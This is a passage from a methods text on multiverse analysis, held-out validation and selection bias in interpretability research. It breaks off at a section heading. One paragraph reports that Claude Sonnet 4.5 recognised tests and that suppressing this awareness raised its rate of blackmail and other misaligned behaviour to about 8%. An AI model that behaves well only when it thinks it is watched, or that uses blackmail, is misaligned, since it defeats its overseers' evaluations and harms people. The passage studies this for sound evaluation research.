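The 87% figure for the 26 heads comes from a single specification, with one data set, one kind of ablation and one output measure. Stating those choices makes the claim accurate, but readers still can't tell what results other reasonable choices would have given. To find out, researchers can do a multiverse analysis, in which they run every defensible specification and report the spread of results.

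### Building the multiverse

Steegen et al. (2016) demonstrated the method on a 2013 study by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, who had reported that fertility makes single women less religious and women in relationships more so ($p = 0.012$ in their first study). Steegen et al. took four steps:

1. List the choices between the raw data and the result. They listed five: which days count as fertile, how to estimate the date of the next period, who counts as single, and two rules for excluding participants.
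2. List the reasonable options for each choice. Where possible, they took these from earlier papers by Durante and collaborators, so the original team would probably have accepted them.
3. Combine the options and drop the combinations that contradict themselves. The first study had 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. In 60 of them, one step used the cycle length a woman reported and another used the length computed from her dates, which left 120.
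4. Run the same test on every remaining version of the data and report all the results.

Only 7 of the 120 versions gave a significant result, and the other p-values were spread over the whole range up to 1. The second study had 210 versions and five outcomes. For each of four outcomes, between 42% and 57% of the versions gave a significant result, and for the fifth, 8% did.

A grid of the results also shows which choices matter. In the second study, the results depended heavily on how to classify women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner", an answer that could describe either group. A clearer question would have removed this choice and cut the two multiverses to 40 and 70 versions. Steegen et al. recommend shrinking a multiverse through better measurement or theory. Fixing all the choices in advance doesn't shrink it, because the researcher runs only one version and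 learns nothing about the others.

### Testing all the results together

The specifications use the same data, so their results tend to rise and fall together. If 7 of 120 are significant, comparing that count with the 6 expected by chance at the 5% level is not enough, because chance alone could easily produce none or 40.

In *Specification Curve*, a working paper behind their 2020 journal article, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) offer a test that allows for this. They first collect all the valid, non-redundant specifications. Taking the logarithm of $x + 1$ and of $x + 1.1$, for instance, would count as one option. They then plot the estimates from smallest to largest, mark the choices behind each one underneath, and compare the whole curve with curves from shuffled data.

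Simonsohn and colleagues re-examined a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of 1,728 specifications, 1,704 gave an estimate in the predicted direction, but only 37 were significant. They then shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and reran every specification each time. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the shuffled data sets, so the joint p-value is 425/500 = 0.85.

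Even the near-perfect agreement about direction was not statistically significant ($p = 0.156$). When feminine names look deadlier by chance in a shuffled data set, they do so in most specifications at once. High agreement across a multiverse is therefore weak evidence until someone compares it with the agreement in null data sets.

The same test can also support a finding. In a field experiment with fictitious job applications, 85 of 90 specifications showed significantly fewer callbacks for applicants with distinctively Black names, and shuffled data almost never matched this ($p < 0.002$).

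Interpretability researchers could apply the test by running every specification on the trained network and on a set of null networks, then counting how many null networks give at least as many positive results as the trained one. Because every network goes through the same specifications, the null results already reflect the overlap between specifications, and researchers don't have to estimate it separately.

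### A multiverse for one circuit

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, built a multiverse for circuit discovery, using GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and circuits are one possible source of evidence. Mahale asked whether two analysts who used the same tool on the same model, but with different reasonable settings, would file compatible statements.

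The study varied seven choices, with every option taken from a published implementation. There were seven discovery objectives, seven ablation methods, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four evaluation metrics, three size thresholds, two prompt variants and five random seeds, which determined the prompts sampled. Two of the ablation methods don't use corrupted prompts, so the planned number of specifications was

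$$7 \times (5 \times 4 + 2) \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 18{,}480$$

One discovery objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these (52.3%), no circuit met the threshold, and the other 7,561 produced a claim.

A fixed program turned each circuit into one of nine possible claims, which combine where the behaviour mostly takes place (early, middle or late layers) with how many components take part (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale avoided using a language model for this step because variation in its outputs would have mixed with variation between the circuits.

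The main result is the flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen specifications give different claims:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of specifications that give claim $c$, and $N$ is the total. Suppose that ten specifications, five with each of two metrics, give these claims:

| | Early layers | Late layers | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 4 | 1 | 0 |
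| Metric B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, and 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 of them agree, so the flip rate is 62/90, or 69%. If everyone uses the same metric, we compare only specifications in the same row, which leaves 40 pairs. Of these, 4 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 16 agree, so the flip rate falls to 60%.

In the real multiverse, the flip rate was 73.2%, compared with about 89% if nine claims were equally common. The most common claim, produced by 41.1% of specifications, was that the circuit is distributed and mostly in early layers. The second most common, produced by 28.5%, was that it is sparse and mostly in late layers. An analyst could therefore report that the circuit for the same behaviour is mostly in early layers or mostly in late ones without making any obvious mistake.

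Fixing one choice at a time helped little.

| Choice fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Kind of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Mahale proposes a rule for regulators under which a claim is "filable" at tolerance $\alpha$ if the share of specifications supporting it is at least $1 - \alpha$. Even at the loosest tolerance in the study, 20%, the most common claim fell short of the required 80% support. A simplified statement with only two possible versions also failed, with 72.9%.

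The rule spares a regulator from deciding which settings are right. But it measures only agreement, so a wrong claim can pass if every option shares the same flaw. For example, Mahale's discovery methods all rely on gradients, so they could all leave the same important head out of the circuit.

### How circuit size distorts the averages

Circuit size affects the flip rate more than any of the seven choices. The rate falls to 57.3% when the claim mentions only the layers, and to 27.1% (confidence interval 25.5% to 28.6%) when the comparison is also limited to circuits of the same size. This is still above the 20% threshold that Mahale set in advance for calling a claim unstable.

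The 27.1% should not be read as typical of a circuit of any given size. If the claim still mentions size, the same-size flip rate is almost identical, at 27.5%. Mahale's breakdown of that rate shows that about 89% of the pairs come from two sizes. Among circuits with 10 connections, 45.4% of pairs disagree, while none do among circuits with 10,000 connections, probably because circuits that large include nearly every component and so all get the same claim. A different mix of sizes would give a very different average.

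The comparison with random circuits also depends on size. At equal sizes, the discovered circuits were more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5% against 42.3% for the random ones. Over all sizes together, the discovered circuits look worse than random ones, which had a flip rate of only 67.7%. But that rate is lowered by random circuits with 1,000 or more connections, which touch all 156 heads and MLPs and so can only ever give one claim. The discovery methods therefore pick up something about the model, though not enough to settle where the behaviour takes place.

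The discarded specifications are another source of distortion because they were spread unevenly across metrics. Only 0.3% of the specifications using comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output degrades when the circuit is removed, were discarded, compared with 77.9% of those using sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounted for 52% of the surviving claims instead of the planned 25%. With equal numbers for each metric, both the flip rate and the most common claim might have been different.

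The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale has preregistered a repeat on Pythia-160M. Mahale also calls the flip rate a lower bound because the software doesn't offer every defensible method. That claim seems too strong, since adding methods that mostly agreed with the most common claim would lower the rate.

### Whether the circuits share a mechanism

The median pair of circuits had an overlap of only 0.04. But the copying study showed that circuits can look different and still do the same thing, an effect called phantom specialisation. If that is happening here, the flip rate would mostly reflect which of many equivalent circuits the software happened to return.

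Mahale replies with a test of behaviour. For each pair of circuits, the study recorded whether both were right or both wrong on the same prompts. They matched on 60.3% of prompts, but two circuits that are usually right will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Here it was 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right says almost nothing about which ones another got right. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

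This reply is weaker than it looks because the smallest circuits, which make up a third of the claims, were right on only about 51% of prompts. If being right means ranking the correct name above the other one, that is no better than guessing, and two circuits that perform at chance will have a kappa near zero whatever they contain. The smallest circuits are poor explanations of the model, so their disagreement can't show that good explanations disagree.

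Kappa has a different problem for the largest circuits, which were right on about 95% of prompts. Two circuits that each fail on a random 5% of prompts would match on 90.5% of prompts but have a kappa of zero. Miao and colleagues avoided kappa for this reason when they measured how well their human reviewers agreed. Large circuits that share a mechanism could therefore get the same low score if their few errors were due to chance. A more convincing test would keep only the circuits that do the task well and check whether the connections found under one specification also help a circuit found under another.

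### Why a chain needs whole-path runs

Researchers often check robustness by changing one choice at a time from the published specification. In the invented study of user expertise, this would cover only 10 of the 288 specifications: the original, two other prompt sets, two other steering strengths, and one alternative for each of the five remaining choices. It would miss any change in the result that appears only when two choices differ at once.

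Such changes arise easily in a chain. On the indirect object task, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small ranks 7th by exact patching and 27th by attribution patching. Suppose a researcher ranks heads by exact patching and keeps the top 50. This head would still be included if the researcher either switched to attribution patching or tightened the cut-off to the top 20. Doing both would remove it, along with every later finding about it. Testing each change separately would not reveal this dependence on the combination.

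Such combined effects can be large. In Mahale's results, the particular combination of ablation method and corrupted prompt accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the ablation method alone accounted for 4.4%. In the fertility data, too, whether one rule for classifying relationships gave a significant result often depended on which days counted as fertile.

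A whole-path run starts again from the first choice that differs and repeats every later stage on the candidates that remain. If a researcher instead takes the ten finalists from the original chain and varies only the steering strength, the results don't cover the candidates that a different filter would have kept.

Many paths share their early stages, so running them all doesn't require a separate full run for each specification. Mahale's metrics and thresholds apply after discovery, so 1,320 discovery runs covered all 15,840 specifications. If the full set is still too large, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random sample of a few thousand. A random sample of 400 paths would be enough to estimate the share that support a claim with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. It would also include combinations of unusual choices, which one-at-a-time checks miss.

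Brain researchers have run complete pipelines on a larger scale. In *AI for Science Should Treat Measurement-to-Dataset Pipelines as Inference Components*, Zhan, Yu and Jia (2026) combined 864 ways of cleaning EEG recordings (electrical signals from the scalp) with 284 ways of measuring how strongly two channels are connected. They used each of the 245,376 resulting pipelines to test whether asymmetry between the two halves of the brain differs between people with depression and healthy people. Many pipelines showed a significant difference in at least one of two data sets, but only one showed a significant and consistent difference in both.

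Zhan and colleagues treat this as a warning about fragile pipelines. We would also expect it if depression has no stable effect on this kind of asymmetry, in which case the one surviving result is probably due to chance. Testing the same pipelines on a difference known to exist would help distinguish these explanations.

### Which versions belong in the multiverse

The most serious criticism of multiverse analysis is that it can hide a good analysis among bad ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out that five yes-or-no choices give 32 specifications. If one answer to each choice is clearly better, only one specification, about 3% of the total, has the better answer every time. With three options per choice, the share falls to 0.4%. The median result then mostly reflects specifications with at least one clearly worse option.

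One of their examples is a study of teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology, which included more than 15,000 ways to measure well-being. Many of these used only a few items from a longer questionnaire. One 25-item questionnaire has a reliability of about 0.80, but the reliability of a single item from it is about 0.14. Noisy measures weaken correlations, so a multiverse full of them will make a real effect look small.

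According to Del Giudice and Gangestad, two options are not equivalent if one measures the same thing better than the other, if one gives a more precise estimate, or if they estimate different effects. They recommend combining options in one multiverse only when there is good reason to think the options are equivalent, and dropping the others when one is clearly better. If nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, researchers can still run a multiverse but should treat it as exploratory.

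Two random samples of prompts from the same template are equivalent. Exact patching is better than attribution patching when there is enough compute to run it, so including both would only add error to the multiverse, unless the aim is to measure how much the approximation matters. It is harder to tell whether replacing activations with zeros is equivalent to replacing them with averages, or whether one is better, because either may push the network into a state it never normally reaches.

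Mahale's options all come from published implementations, which shows that researchers use them but not that they are equally good or measure the same thing. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure different things. If a network has backup heads, removing a circuit may do little harm even though the circuit performs the task well on its own. Some of the 73.2% therefore probably reflects different questions with different correct answers. Holding the metric constant removes this source of disagreement and still leaves 59.4%, though the ablation methods may also differ in what they measure.

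Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, accept these distinctions in theory but doubt that researchers can apply them reliably. They expect uncertain cases to be common, because researchers often don't know how the things they study affect each other. Without preregistration, a researcher could also decide which options are equivalent after seeing which ones support the preferred result, which makes the choice of what to include another forking path. As a partial remedy, *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) suggests having a larger group of people decide which paths to include.

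According to Rohrer and colleagues, the problem also depends on the purpose of the multiverse. A multiverse meant to criticise a study can reasonably include any analysis its researchers might plausibly have run, even an inferior one. If the aim is to estimate an effect, every specification has to estimate the same effect. They cite a reanalysis of the 29-team study of red cards, which found much less variation in the results when it included only analyses that plausibly addressed the same question.

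They also warn against reading the share of specifications as a probability. The early-layer claim came from 41.1% of Mahale's specifications, but that doesn't give it a 41.1% chance of being true. Listing three more variants of a method that favours early layers would raise the share without adding any evidence about GPT-2.

This reply seems right that the options are hard to sort, but researchers still need to try. They can make the disagreement easier to resolve by giving a reason for each option and reporting the results for every combination, so that readers who reject an option can leave out the results that use it.

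### Comparing one result with the paths not taken

A multiverse can also show how unusual one published result is. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value for this purpose. Let $t_0$ be the reported result, and let $T(A)$ be the result of analysing the same data by path $A$, drawn at random from a stated distribution of acceptable paths:

$$m(t_0) = 2 \min\{P(T(A) \le t_0),\; P(T(A) \ge t_0)\}$$

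A p-value compares the reported result with what the same analysis would give on other data, whereas an m-value compares it with what other analyses would give on the same data. If 20 of 1,000 paths give a result at least as high as the reported one, $m = 0.04$.

The hard part is obtaining the distribution of paths, because researchers rarely record the analyses they drop. Miao and colleagues generate it with AI agents, in a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. To study how immigration affects support for welfare, they took the agents from their experiment on opposing beliefs and added 20 with no stated belief. They logged every model the agents fitted, more than 6,000 in all, and kept the 4,392 that passed a review by another company's AI model.

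About 71% of these gave a negative effect. The middle 95% of the Z statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. Measured in effect size, this range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis.

Miao and colleagues then computed m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the teams had drawn their analyses from the same distribution as the agents, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' and 16.7% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05.

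Miao and colleagues interpret this excess as a sign of substantial selective reporting, but it could have other causes. About 20% of the human analyses used types of model that no agent had used, and people who use a wider range of methods will get more extreme results even if they never look for them. The teams also had less reason than usual to select results, because everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found.

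A low m-value shows that a result is unusual, not that it is wrong. Suppose 98% of the paths use attribution patching and miss a saturated head, while the other 2% use exact patching and find a large effect. The correct result would then have an m-value of about 0.04.

AI agents make this kind of analysis affordable. The whole reference distribution cost about \$100, or \$1.68 per agent, and researchers can use it to judge every published claim on the same question. For an interpretability pipeline, they would also have to pay to run the studied model. Agents also keep a record of the analyses they drop, and they may try options that one researcher wouldn't think of.

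The m-value depends on which agents, instructions and beliefs produced the paths. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the distribution with an OpenAI model, the new m-values had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the old ones. This is reassuring, but different models may tend to choose the same methods, and agreement between them can't reveal a method that neither uses. At less than two cents per specification, someone who wants a particular answer could also search thousands of defensible analyses and publish only the most favourable one.

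### Finding choices that nobody listed

Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice, and Mahale's grid also had seven. A list written in advance keeps the results comparable, but a multiverse analysis can't measure the effect of a choice that isn't on the list.

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) works in the opposite direction, from finished analyses back to the choices. It uses language models to extract each decision from an analyst's code and to group decisions that do the same thing under different names. It then treats two decisions as rival options at the same fork if one competent analyst could not make both in a single script.

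Balaji and colleagues applied this to 223 analyses of the red card data, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams. They found 317 forks with 777 options. To find the forks where analysts disagreed substantially, they computed the effective number of options, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of analyses that chose option $i$. An even split between two options gives 2, and a 90–10 split gives 1.2. Seventeen forks had a value above 1.5 and appeared in at least a quarter of the analyses.

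An earlier study of the same AI analyses used a fixed list of choices that omitted about 60% of the decision points analysts most often reached. From the written reports alone, Balaji and colleagues could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human ones. A researcher who builds an interpretability multiverse from the methods sections of earlier papers would probably miss many choices too, and would do better to start from the code.

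The exact number of forks is unreliable, because repeated runs on identical input gave between about 281 and 317, and human raters found that some forks combined two separate choices. The common forks were much more stable. All 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in one complete run appeared unchanged in a second. Extracting and organising the decisions cost \$804, and the method has so far been applied to only one data set.

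Someone could also use such a map to pick the path that leads to the answer they prefer. Balaji and colleagues therefore designed their viewer to show how much each fork contributes to the variation in results, but not the direction in which each option moves them.

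## Held-out validation at every stage

A multiverse analysis can run thousands of specifications on the same prompts, so a peculiarity of those prompts can affect every result. To check whether a result holds without that peculiarity, researchers need held-out data that they haven't used to make any earlier choice. They make choices at every stage of a chained pipeline, so a single split into training and test prompts is often not enough.

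### Splitting the prompts three ways

Suppose a researcher wants to find the attention heads in GPT-2 small that matter for a task. Before running anything, they divide their prompt pairs into discovery, selection and confirmation sets. They use attribution patching on the discovery set to estimate the effects of all 144 heads, and keep the top 20. They then measure the effects of those 20 directly with activation patching on the selection set, and choose the best five. Finally, they patch the five again on the confirmation set and report only these last scores, because the winner's curse inflates the selection scores.

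Neufeld and colleagues explain that an ordinary confidence interval from the confirmation set is valid whatever the researcher did earlier, because its prompts are independent of the ones that guided the choices. The researcher may have followed a hunch, moved the cut-off, or forgotten why they dropped a head. Methods that correct for selection without extra data usually need an exact description of how the selection happened. Splitting the data doesn't work, however, if the question is about something that exists in only one of the sets. For example, if a researcher picks the prompt on which a circuit fails worst, the other sets contain no information about that prompt.

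Splitting the data reduces statistical power. Suppose a head's true average effect is 0.2 times the standard deviation of its effect across prompt pairs. If the researcher had named this head in advance, a test on 300 pairs at the 5% level would detect the effect 93% of the time. With only 100 pairs in the confirmation set, the chance is 52%, and the head must first pass the two earlier stages.

Attribution patching takes three model runs per pair, two forward and one backward. Exact patching takes one run for each head on each pair, plus two runs for each new pair to get the normal output and the activations to patch in.

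| Design | Prompt pairs | Model runs | Chance that the final test detects the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pairs at every stage | 300 | 6,900 | No valid test |
| Three sets of 100 | 300 | 3,200 | 52% |
| Three sets of 300 | 900 | 9,600 | 93% |

Splitting the pairs into three small sets takes fewer runs than reusing all of them at every stage, since each pair goes through only one stage. If a template can supply 900 pairs as easily as 300, the researcher can keep full power with about 40% more runs than reuse. Splitting is much harder when the questions are written by hand. If OpenAI's team had split the 44 questions in its persona study, each stage would have had only 14 or 15.

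### Nested cross-validation

When prompts are scarce, researchers can rerun the whole chain inside cross-validation. In a five-fold version with 300 pairs, they set aside 60, use 120 for discovery and 120 for selection, and test the selected heads on the 60. They repeat this until every pair has been used for testing once. Each round has to start from all 144 heads, or the test pairs will already have influenced the short list, as happened with the detector built from random latents.

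This takes 17,100 model runs if the researcher saves nothing between rounds. It takes at most 6,900 if every round shortlists the same 20 heads and the researcher stores each score for reuse. If a stage trains a probe on these prompts, the researcher has to train it again in every round.

Nested cross-validation estimates how well the *procedure* works, but it doesn't confirm a particular head. If the same head is selected in all five rounds, its average test score is its average over all 300 pairs, the same number the researcher would have got by reusing the data. The method is still right on average, because in other data sets different heads are selected in different rounds and do worse when tested. But a claim about one named head needs its own confirmation set.

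### What counts as new data

Drawing new names for the same sentence template produces new data only in a very limited sense. Other kinds of new data test broader claims.

| What is new | What stays the same | What the result supports if it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Template, task and model | The score was not luck with the original names |
| Templates | Task and model | The components matter for the task, not just for one wording |
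| Tasks | Model | The components have a more general function |
| Training seed | Architecture and training data | This kind of training tends to produce the mechanism |
| Model | Task | The mechanism is common among language models |

Components don't carry over directly to a new seed or model, because head 11 in layer 4 of one network has no particular connection with head 11 in layer 4 of another that started from different random weights. The researcher has to run the chain again or look for a head that does the same job. Either way, the new test covers the description of the mechanism rather than the original list of components.

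A lower score on new data doesn't always mean that selection inflated the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had compared image classifiers for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures closely, yet accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They divide the change in a classifier's error rate $L$ into three parts:

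$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

Here $S$ is the old test set and $S'$ the new one, and $D$ and $D'$ are the populations of photographs they were drawn from. The adaptivity part comes from reusing the old test set, the distribution part from the difference between the two populations, and the sampling part from chance in drawing the new set.

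Differences in distribution can change accuracy substantially even when the data seem to come from the same source. Recht and colleagues built three new ImageNet test sets from one pool of candidate photographs, varying only how often paid workers had matched each photograph to its label. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one, 3.2 lower on another, and 2.1 higher on the third.

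A researcher can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If a circuit's score falls on new names in the old template, the original score was partly luck. If the score holds on new names but falls on new templates, the circuit is real but narrower than the researcher thought.

### How a held-out set wears out

A researcher who looks at a held-out score, changes the circuit and looks again is using the held-out prompts for selection. How quickly this makes the scores unreliable depends on whether the candidates were fixed beforehand. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller et al., 2019) puts the largest error among $k$ candidates fixed in advance on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ with $n$ held-out examples. If each new candidate can depend on earlier scores, the error can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 20 candidates and 100 prompts, ignoring constants,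 these are 0.17 and 0.45. With 10,000 prompts, they are ten times smaller.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the problem on random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept a variable only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a threshold in both, then combined the 500 strongest variables into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on both the training set and the held-out set, which had helped to choose the variables, but 50% accurate on fresh data.

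Their remedy, called Thresholdout, puts software between the analyst and the held-out set. For a circuit, it would work like this:

1. The researcher asks for an average between 0 and 1, such as the share of prompts on which the circuit agrees with the full model.
2. The software computes this average on both the training set and the held-out set.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 plus a little random noise, the software returns the training average.
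4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the software stops answering.

Suppose the circuit agrees with the model on 87% of training prompts. If the held-out figure is 85%, the researcher will usually see 87% again, which tells them only that the two figures are close. If it is 70%, they see that figure with noise added, perhaps 71%, and have one fewer correction left. The noise limits the influence of any single held-out prompt on the answers, so the researcher can't gradually fit the circuit to those prompts. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the variables a weak real connection with the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

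The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. The number that do can grow only with the square of the set's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticises this limit and proposes a mechanism that can test a much wider class of hypotheses.

For interpretability, the size of the held-out set is probably the bigger obstacle. The published guarantee would require about 14 million held-out examples to answer 100 questions with a budget of ten corrections and a 95% chance that every error is below 0.1. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the guarantee's constants for direct use, and their own experiment worked with 10,000 examples and looser settings. But many interpretability studies have only a few hundred examples.

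They also describe a variant, SparseValidate, that handles any yes-or-no question about the held-out set until too many checks have failed. A researcher could use it to check whether a circuit found on the held-out prompts shares at least 80% of its connections with the one found on the training prompts. Thresholdout can't be used for this because overlap between circuits isn't an average over prompts. Where a template can generate more prompts, though, drawing a new confirmation set for each claim is simpler.

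### Why benchmarks survived heavy reuse

Machine learning researchers have reused test sets for years, apparently without much harm. When Recht and colleagues tested old and new classifiers on their rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, the classifiers ranked almost the same as on the originals. Each extra point of accuracy on the original set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new set for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If researchers had been fitting their classifiers to the old photographs, later classifiers should have improved less on the new photographs than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues can't rule out that reuse lowered every classifier's new score by a similar amount, but they think harder photographs are a more likely cause of the drop in accuracy on the new sets.

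In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) avoided that ambiguity by studying 120 Kaggle competitions. Entrants see their scores on a public part of the test set throughout the competition, but their scores on a private part decide the final ranking. Most competitions split the test set at random, so a gap between the two scores mainly reflects overfitting or chance. Some competitions had up to 35,000 submissions, yet any overfitting typically lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

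Similarity between models may explain part of this. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that, on average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been unrelated. Choosing the best of several similar models, or of several latents that respond to nearly the same thing, leaves less room for a high score by luck than choosing among unrelated ones.

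These results carry over only partly to interpretability. The classifiers' agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, while the circuits in Mahale's multiverse had a kappa of 0.015. Many of those circuits, however, were no better than guessing. Latents in a large dictionary can differ even more. Similarity is therefore more likely to protect a researcher who compares a few variants of one good circuit than one who filters thousands of latents.

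The test sets are also much smaller. The standard set-up in CircuitKIT uses 256 examples for evaluation, while Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000. In the Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy, the large gaps came mainly from faulty splits or very small test sets, some with 90, 100 or 209 examples. Another test set had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these cases as overfitting, because such scores are noisy anyway. Ten thousand prompts built from one template and six names would have the same weakness as the recordings from seven people.

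The organisers of an interpretability benchmark could test this directly by keeping a private set of prompts, as Kaggle does, and publishing the gap between public and private scores.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Held-out prompts protect against luck but not against a score that measures the wrong thing. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether selecting circuits by faithfulness finds the ones that best reproduce a model's behaviour. They ran four discovery methods up to 30 times each on four tasks in pretrained language models, including the indirect object task, and compared circuits of equal size from the same method.

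Geng and colleagues scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 validation prompts by how close its output probabilities were to the full model's. They then used 100 separate test prompts to measure how often the circuit gave the model's own answer (or, on one task, a valid answer). In this test, they replaced signals from outside the circuit with activations from other prompts (resampling). They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score does worse on the test prompts.

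When the faithfulness score also used resampling, it misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method. The higher-ranked circuits in these pairs were only 0.9 to 2.0 points worse on average, so with 100 test prompts some of the misrankings are probably noise.

Scoring faithfulness with zeros in place of the outside signals made the rankings much worse. For circuits from Edge-SP, a method that learns which connections to keep, the score misranked 42.9% of pairs, and in those pairs the chosen circuit was 11.75 points worse on average. Averaged over all Edge-SP pairs, choosing by this score would therefore lose about five points compared with always choosing the better circuit.

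The 11.75 points are too many to come from a few odd prompts, but they do depend on how circuits are scored. Validation replaced activations outside the circuit with zeros, while the test replaced them with activations from another prompt, so the result partly shows that the two methods rank circuits differently. A researcher who trusts zeroing more could reply that the test ranking is the wrong one. Zeroing seems the weaker choice here, since it can push a network into states it never normally reaches, but resampling can also disrupt a circuit.

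Geng and colleagues tested this explanation on 100 pairs of circuits that the score had misranked on both the validation and test prompts. The pairs came from these tasks and from artificial models with known mechanisms. The researchers restored some of the full model's own signals around each circuit, trying up to 50 random choices of signals per pair on the validation prompts. When a choice corrected the ranking, they checked it on the test prompts. For 96 pairs, at least one choice corrected the ranking on both sets. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the wrong rankings, though it would be weaker if the same search could overturn correct rankings just as easily.

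All the indirect object prompts in this study come from one template, so the held-out prompts show only which circuit does better on new names, not on new wording. Geng and colleagues also point out that a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them.

### Success on a downstream task

Researchers who take the pragmatic view of explanations validate a finding by using it on a measurable task. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda presented in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, calls this a "proxy task" and recommends a check that doesn't rely only on interpretability's own concepts. On this view, a latent's effect on the output and top examples that seem to concern evaluation are weak evidence. Showing that a vector built from prompts about evaluation changes how often a model resorts to blackmail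 is better evidence.

The main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Anthropic could not have learned from any faithfulness score that its tests were overestimating the model's good behaviour.

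Testing on downstream tasks can also show that an idea is wrong. A Google DeepMind team expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to generalize better to unfamiliar data because their parts were easier to interpret. They mostly didn't, and the team learned more from this result than from months of improving reconstruction scores.

Success on a task is weak evidence for a detailed account of its mechanism. Google DeepMind says that the researchers who steered Sonnet had a highly incomplete understanding of what was happening inside it. If steering can work with so little understanding, its success can't show that a fuller explanation is correct. The same problem appeared when edits to a fact worked at almost every layer, and when fine-tuning a random 30% of components worked as well as fine-tuning the top-scoring ones. Success supports a proposed mechanism only to the extent that success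 would have been less likely without it.

Choosing a downstream task also creates forking paths. Google DeepMind allows researchers to choose the proxy task after they have their findings. That is reasonable during exploration, but someone who tries five tasks and reports only the one that worked has again selected a result. Choosing a steering vector raises a similar problem. Google DeepMind warns against optimising the vector for its effect on misalignment, but also notes that many vectors make the model less likely to say it is being tested but don't produce blackmail, so researchers have to explore further. If they keep exploring until blackmail appears, the final blackmail rate is no longer an independent test.

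Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the vector on one set of scenarios and measuring misalignment once on another. They can also steer with vectors of the same size made from unrelated prompts. If these vectors also raise the misalignment rate to 8%, the rise probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from a change in evaluation awareness.

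## Statistical methods that account for selection

Testing on new prompts removes the inflation in a score that came from earlier selection, but running many tests can still produce false positives. A researcher who tests 1,000 irrelevant latents will get p-values below 0.05 for about 50 of them. Researchers may also have no new prompts to use, for example if they have only a few dozen handwritten questions. Statisticians have developed corrections for both problems.

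### Correcting for the number of tests

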